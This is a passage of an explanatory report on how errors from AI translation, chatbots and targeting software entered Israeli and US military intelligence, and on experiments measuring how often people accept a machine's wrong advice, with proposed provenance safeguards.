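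In one case, a machine translation gave the wrong meaning for an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The person responsible for verifying the translation did not notice the error at first, and people discussing payments could have ended up on target lists. An intelligence officer, who said he was there only by chance, caught the error.

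A word with one common meaning and one rare, incriminating meaning creates its own base-rate problem. Suppose the word occurs in 10,000 intercepted calls, 9,990 of them about money and ten about grenade launchers. A program that wrongly translated it as "grenade launcher" in 1% of the calls about money would flag about 100 of those calls, along with at most ten that were really about launchers. It would translate the word correctly about 99% of the time, but more than nine in ten of the calls it flagged would be about money.

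The other mistake involved a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which was attached to several people's profiles. It listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in one area of Gaza. According to the officer, the system had misidentified the students as potential militants, and the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in people's files. He said they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed.

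This anonymous officer is the only source for both stories, and he says he caught both errors himself. His account does not establish which software misread the spreadsheet, so it may not have been a language model. He also gave no case in which a faulty translation led to a death. His stories are good evidence that errors of this kind can pass a first check, but they don't show how many pass every check.

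Other parts of the investigation have firmer support. The reporters examined internal company data and documents and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, most of them anonymously. According to the data, the military used Microsoft and OpenAI's AI services nearly 200 times as much in March 2024 as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. It used transcription and translation tools heavily. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can produce passages that nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric. An invented threat in a transcript would be especially harmful because, according to an officer who used Lavender, intercepted calls also feed into that system's scores.

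The Israeli military says that AI makes intelligence more accurate. It requires an Arabic speaker to check translations, which should catch many errors, but the reviewer in the grenade launcher story initially missed one. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, said on the record that up to 20 people used to spend a day or more reviewing a single strike. The military now approves hundreds of strikes a week. At the old rate, 300 strikes a week would occupy more than 850 reviewers working seven days a week.

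It is hard to tell whether AI contributed to a particular death. In November 2023 an Israeli strike in southern Lebanon hit a car carrying Hoda Hijazi, her mother and her three daughters, who were 10, 12 and 14. Only Hijazi survived. An Israeli intelligence officer told reporters that AI had probably helped locate a residence, but that the error could have occurred at any point. The military denied using AI systems during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

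Microsoft acknowledged in May 2025 that it had sold AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war. It said it had found no evidence that the military had used them to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. The officers' account is compatible with that statement if Microsoft could not see how the military used translations after they left its servers. Later that year, Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's Unit 8200. A Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributes the decision to revelations about a huge archive of intercepted calls, which concerned mass surveillance rather than translation errors.

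### Unit 8200's own language model

Unit 8200 was also building its own language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reports that it did so because OpenAI had refused to let the unit install its model on an internal, offline system, and because existing models handled formal Arabic but not the dialects people speak on the phone. Transcripts of everyday speech are scarce on the internet, but Unit 8200 had millions of intercepted conversations, and even a call telling someone to come outside was useful for training.

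The main claims have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The army was building a language model from its Arabic intelligence data | A public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the project's lead, and three anonymous security sources |
| The training data amounted to about 100 billion words | One anonymous source |
| Smaller language models already pick out Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack Israelis | Two anonymous sources |
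| Language models and mass surveillance have led to more frequent arrests in the West Bank | Anonymous intelligence sources |

The large model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the army had begun using it. Sources expected it to answer questions about specific people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said an officer could use such a chatbot to find out whether two people had ever met. He warned that these models often produce answers that make no sense.

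If the chatbot retrieves the relevant calls and shows them to the officer, the officer can check whether the two people in them really met. If it answers from its training alone, there may be no particular call to check, and the officer would be relying on the kind of answer ChatGPT gave about Holmen. +972 Magazine does not report which method the unit chose.

The intelligence sources considered accuracy a less pressing problem in the West Bank than the number of arrests the tools make possible. Commanders who don't know Arabic can now read intercepted material in Hebrew and choose suspects from a growing list. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month," one source said. Under such a quota, a more accurate model might change whom soldiers arrest without reducing the number of arrests.

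The Israeli army can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months at a time, without charge and on undisclosed evidence. Several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone. If a translation turns a detainee's remark about a payment into one about a weapon, the detainee may never learn of the error, even though they could explain it in a minute. The military declined to answer specific questions and said professionals use its tools in a rigorous process to ensure maximum accuracy.

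### A chatbot's error in an official report

An American case shows how text from a language model can come to be trusted like a finished intelligence report. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, the US military received a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

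Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises an account in which an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

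Officials called off the operation after they examined the intelligence report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). By then, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

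The story comes from four anonymous sources, and the military did not respond to requests for comment. It concerns a ship's cargo, so it is not direct evidence of how models handle records about people. But an analyst could turn a chatbot's answer about a person into an official report in the same two steps. The standard format is useful when readers can take it as a sign that a trained analyst has weighed the sources, but here it gave that impression of a conclusion nobody had properly checked.

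Using a chatbot to combine sources made the problem worse. A false conclusion based on a single manifest would have looked poorly supported, but one that also drew on intercepts and public information would appear to have three kinds of evidence behind it, even if the intercepts had nothing to do with nuclear parts.

### How one source becomes two

A feedback loop could follow. Suppose an informant tells the police that James Reid "may have" delivered a package for a smuggling gang. A language model summarises this as "Reid delivers packages for the gang", and an officer files the summary. Months later, another officer asks what the force knows about Reid. The software retrieves the informant's report and the summary, and the model's answer cites two sources linking him to the gang. If the officer files that answer as well, the next search will return three documents linking him to the gang.

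This loop needs only software that can search text written by earlier software, not the new investigations and retraining that the loops in fraud models need.

A little arithmetic shows how quickly the error grows. Suppose that, before the tip, there was a 1% chance that Reid worked for the gang, and that informants are ten times as likely to make such a report about a real member as about an innocent person. Each report that an officer treats as independent multiplies the odds by ten:

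| Documents counted as separate sources | Apparent chance that Reid works for the gang |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

The real chance is 9% in every row, because there is only one informant. This calculation assumes that each summary keeps the informant's doubt. If a summary turns "may have" into a plain statement, an officer might give it even more weight than the original.

The accounts of the Chinese ship and of Israeli intelligence do not describe a complete loop of this kind. In the ship case, the loop began when a model's conclusion became an official report and circulated, but officials discovered the error before anyone is known to have cited that report in support of a second one. In policing, Kimberlee Williams's case in Maryland came close without a language model, when one face search appeared to be two pieces of evidence.

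No complete loop is known, but this is only slightly reassuring. An officer who sees that two documents agree has little reason to suspect that one paraphrases the other, and software that rewords a text removes the repeated phrases that used to reveal copying.

### Records that would break the loop

The most useful protection would be a permanent identifier for every original item, such as an intercepted call, an informant's report or a photograph. Any summary or translation would include the identifiers of the originals it was based on, and software would count distinct originals instead of documents. Reid's file would then show three documents and one source. Text written by the model should also have a label, so that a later search can use it to find the original but never count it as evidence.

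Intelligence agencies have a serious objection to revealing where a report came from, because it can endanger an informant. But an officer could avoid counting the same informant twice without knowing who the informant is, using a code that reveals only whether two reports share an origin. The agency would have to make sure that nobody could identify the informant by comparing reports with the same code.

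The system would have to attach these identifiers automatically, because an analyst who pastes a manifest into a chatbot and copies the answer into a report template will otherwise lose them. Even with identifiers attached, a model might cite a real intercept that does not support its claim. Each important sentence should therefore link to the exact passage or moment in the recording, with any doubts expressed in the original shown beside it, so that a reviewer can check the claim in seconds.

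When software links two records as belonging to the same person, it should keep both records intact and note which details the link was based on, such as a matching passport number or only a similar name. An officer who discovers that the link is wrong can then undo it. If the software has blended the records into a single summary, someone must go through it sentence by sentence to work out which person each fact describes.

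Corrections also have to reach the records derived from the original. If a translator discovers that a call was about a payment, the system should use the identifiers to find every summary, profile and target nomination that relied on the old translation, and suspend each one until someone has reviewed it. Without the identifiers, a false summary can remain in the same file as the corrected translation for years, as out-of-date entries did on the terrorist watchlist.

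Even good records do not show whether the original item is harmless. The exam list was a real spreadsheet and would have had a valid identifier. But a record of its origin would have shown that the case against several people rested on one file called "finals", and an officer who could read Arabic could then have opened it and seen that it was an exam list.

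## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

An officer who opens a file called "finals" and finds an exam list still has to overrule the software that flagged the students. Researchers can measure how often people overrule mistaken software by giving them questions with known answers, along with advice that is sometimes wrong.

A good test records people's answers before they see the machine's advice, because someone who agrees with the machine may have reached the same answer alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a common method of counting how often people change their first answer to match the advice. Changing a right answer to match wrong advice is a sign of automation bias, and keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice is a sign of algorithm aversion.

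### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictures showed their own military's aircraft or an enemy's. After a first answer, participants usually got advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most, changing their answer after AI advice about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so these rates include both good and bad changes.

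In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft. The advice came with a note that the adviser had either had extensive testing or was still in testing. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not always check the advice. The main results therefore come from the five easier rounds:

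| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is about twice the second because it has a different denominator. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The last row comes from a regression on only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, which also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. If half the advice was wrong, the shares in the second row would become 20 out of about 258 (7.8%) and 143 out of about 796 (18.0%), so the denominator would explain nearly all of the difference.

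The figures of about 45% are a poor measure of algorithm aversion because Kahn and colleagues seem to count everyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it, including people who had been right from the start. A true rate would cover only people whose first answer was wrong. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, 229 rejections would be a rate of 89%, which is hard to believe of people who got 77% of the practice rounds right without help. The finding that cadets were as averse to good advice as civilians is therefore much weaker than the finding that they were less likely to follow bad advice.

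Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians' rate hardly changed. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but an army that oversells its software will lead its more discerning officers to trust it too much.

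Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' lower rate of overtrust, but accept that they cannot prove it. Their regression gives little support to the idea that teaching about AI helped, because people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice. The groups were also tested at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the cadets' advantage, but this adjustment may not account for differences in effort.

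The test was also much easier than real targeting, and less was at stake. The pictures were simple, the reward was a bonus of 0.1% of course marks, and nobody could die. The participants were student cadets, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The test did not measure whether people notice a threat or a school that the AI has not flagged. Because the AI was right only about half the time, the results may understate overtrust in a more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of overtrust when a machine is consistently accurate.

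### Comparing faces after an algorithm's verdict

Experiments with faces are closer to what police and border officers do. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or two different people. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed 376 volunteers pairs of faces with labels saying whether they were the same person. The labels influenced the volunteers' judgements whether they were told the labels came from a computer or a person. A detective who compares two photographs after a colleague has called them a match is therefore not making an independent judgement, and the same is true of a witness when police build a lineup around a lookalike. Barragan, Howard and colleagues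 (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when masks made the faces harder to compare.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured both the benefit and the harm of automated advice. They showed 129 American adults 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants first judged alone whether each pair showed the same person, then saw a simulated system's verdict and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time, which meant it was wrong on six pairs.

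The system's advice raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Correct verdicts led participants to fix 1,513 wrong answers, while wrong verdicts led them to abandon 138 right ones. But their final answers contained nearly three times as many errors as the system would have made alone. Most of these errors were wrong answers that participants kept after a correct verdict. The published counts imply that when a participant was wrong and the system was right, the participant accepted the correction only about half the time.

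These people were also poor at catching the system's mistakes. On the six pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its starting level after they saw the verdict, depending on how long they had viewed the faces. They changed to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time when they had first guessed, but only 7% when they had felt sure. The faces disappeared before the verdict appeared, so they couldn't look again, whereas a real reviewer usually could.

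Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a real system that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs of faces, and told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. Anyone who copied all its answers would have got a perfect score, but nobody got one. Some participants saw the system's similarity score and others only its verdict. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were overconfident about difficult pairs and more inclined to call a pair a match, which in a police search makes a false accusation more likely.

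Rare errors are especially hard to catch. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people judged whether pairs of faces matched. They missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatches when only one pair in ten was. If the same holds for software errors, reviewers would miss a larger share of them as a system became more accurate and its errors rarer.

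Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also get people killed. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training that made reviewers distrust every output could therefore cause some civilian deaths while preventing others.

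### Advice from language models

Unlike a typical aircraft identifier or face matcher, a language model gives reasons for its answer in fluent prose. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how language models influence people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

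Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

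The researchers randomly decided who had access to the chatbot, so the drop from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that bad advice led people to get puzzles wrong that they would otherwise have solved. People with access chose when to ask, so those who followed the wrong answers may have been the ones who were already stuck, but that alone would not explain the drop.

Advice from a language model can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about obscure details of films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, with questions chosen so that the model nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the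 time. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

When the AI's advice appeared on the screen without being requested, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. When people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, the share was 7% with the advice and 39% without AI. Because the researchers chose questions the model would get wrong, the results do not show how often AI advice does harm in general. They do suggest that a reviewer who sees a suggested name will find it harder to conclude that the person cannot be identified.

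Explanations can make people more likely to accept a machine's correct advice without making them better at rejecting its wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised the acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations may therefore improve results when most of the advice is right.

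### Which remedies work

Shaw and Nave got their best results by paying people 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and telling them after each puzzle whether they were correct. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones.

To see what these rates could mean for a list of suspects, suppose software proposes 1,000 names and 900 are correct, the 90% precision that Israeli staff reported for Lavender. If reviewers accepted right and wrong names at the same rates as people in these experiments, the results would be:

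| Reviewers' behaviour | Correct names accepted | Wrong names accepted | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, no payment or feedback | 788 | 80 | 90.8% |
| Puzzles, payment and feedback | 830 | 58 | 93.5% |
| Advice without explanations | 629 | 60 | 91.3% |
| Advice with explanations | 671 | 62 | 91.5% |

The participants in these experiments weren't checking identities, and people may behave differently when nine suggestions in ten are right. But the table shows that reviewers can reject hundreds of correct names and still accept most of the wrong ones, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that they reviewed carefully. The best group had immediate feedback and would still accept 58 of the 100 wrong names. An officer who approves a target may not learn for months, if at all, that the person was innocent.

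*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the machine's advice took less effort than doing the task alone. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased people's reliance on a chatbot, while links to sources helped them reject its wrong answers. These findings strengthen the case for linking summaries to the original recordings, although the research cited in *Is That Clear?* also found that sources could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

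Showing uncertainty can also reduce overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies that did this with numerical scores or with phrases such as "I'm not sure but...". But many models are just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right, and a model that hedged at random would lead reviewers to reject good advice as well as bad.

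Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures, called cognitive forcing, reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. In the face experiment by Hua and colleagues, people also answered alone first, and many still abandoned correct answers after seeing the machine's.

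A reviewer's first answer is more useful if the reviewer cannot simply replace it. Hua and colleagues note that statistically combining separate judgements by people and algorithms can produce better results than either alone. An agency could also record each reviewer's first answer and send every disagreement with the machine to someone who has seen neither answer. This would take longer, and staff might resist it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective forcing measures frustrating or cumbersome.

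There is little evidence that extra time alone helps people catch the machine's errors. Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3% of the time when they had 30 seconds per puzzle and 74.6% when they had no limit. In the face experiment, wrong verdicts did less damage when people had viewed the faces for 10 seconds instead of 2, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference may be due to chance. Neither experiment gave people new evidence to consult in the extra time, such as a recent satellite image.

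### Whether training is enough

Professionals with experience or training in AI still follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the later ones.

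*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received its normal advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment.

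Doctors in the trial were still susceptible to bad advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the damage. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models when they also receive training in AI. This and the West Point results are good reasons to provide training, but none of these studies shows that it eliminates overtrust.

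Training also helps reviewers only if they have time to apply it, and Lavender's 20-second reviews did not give them that time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to a machine when its advice is harder to verify.

Orders and quotas can keep even a trained reviewer with enough time from correcting the machine's errors. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the resulting errors would then be due to senior commanders' decisions rather than one operator's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Reviewers who are ordered to trust the machine's output, as Lavender's were, or who must meet an arrest quota have much less freedom to disagree with it than participants in the experiments above had.
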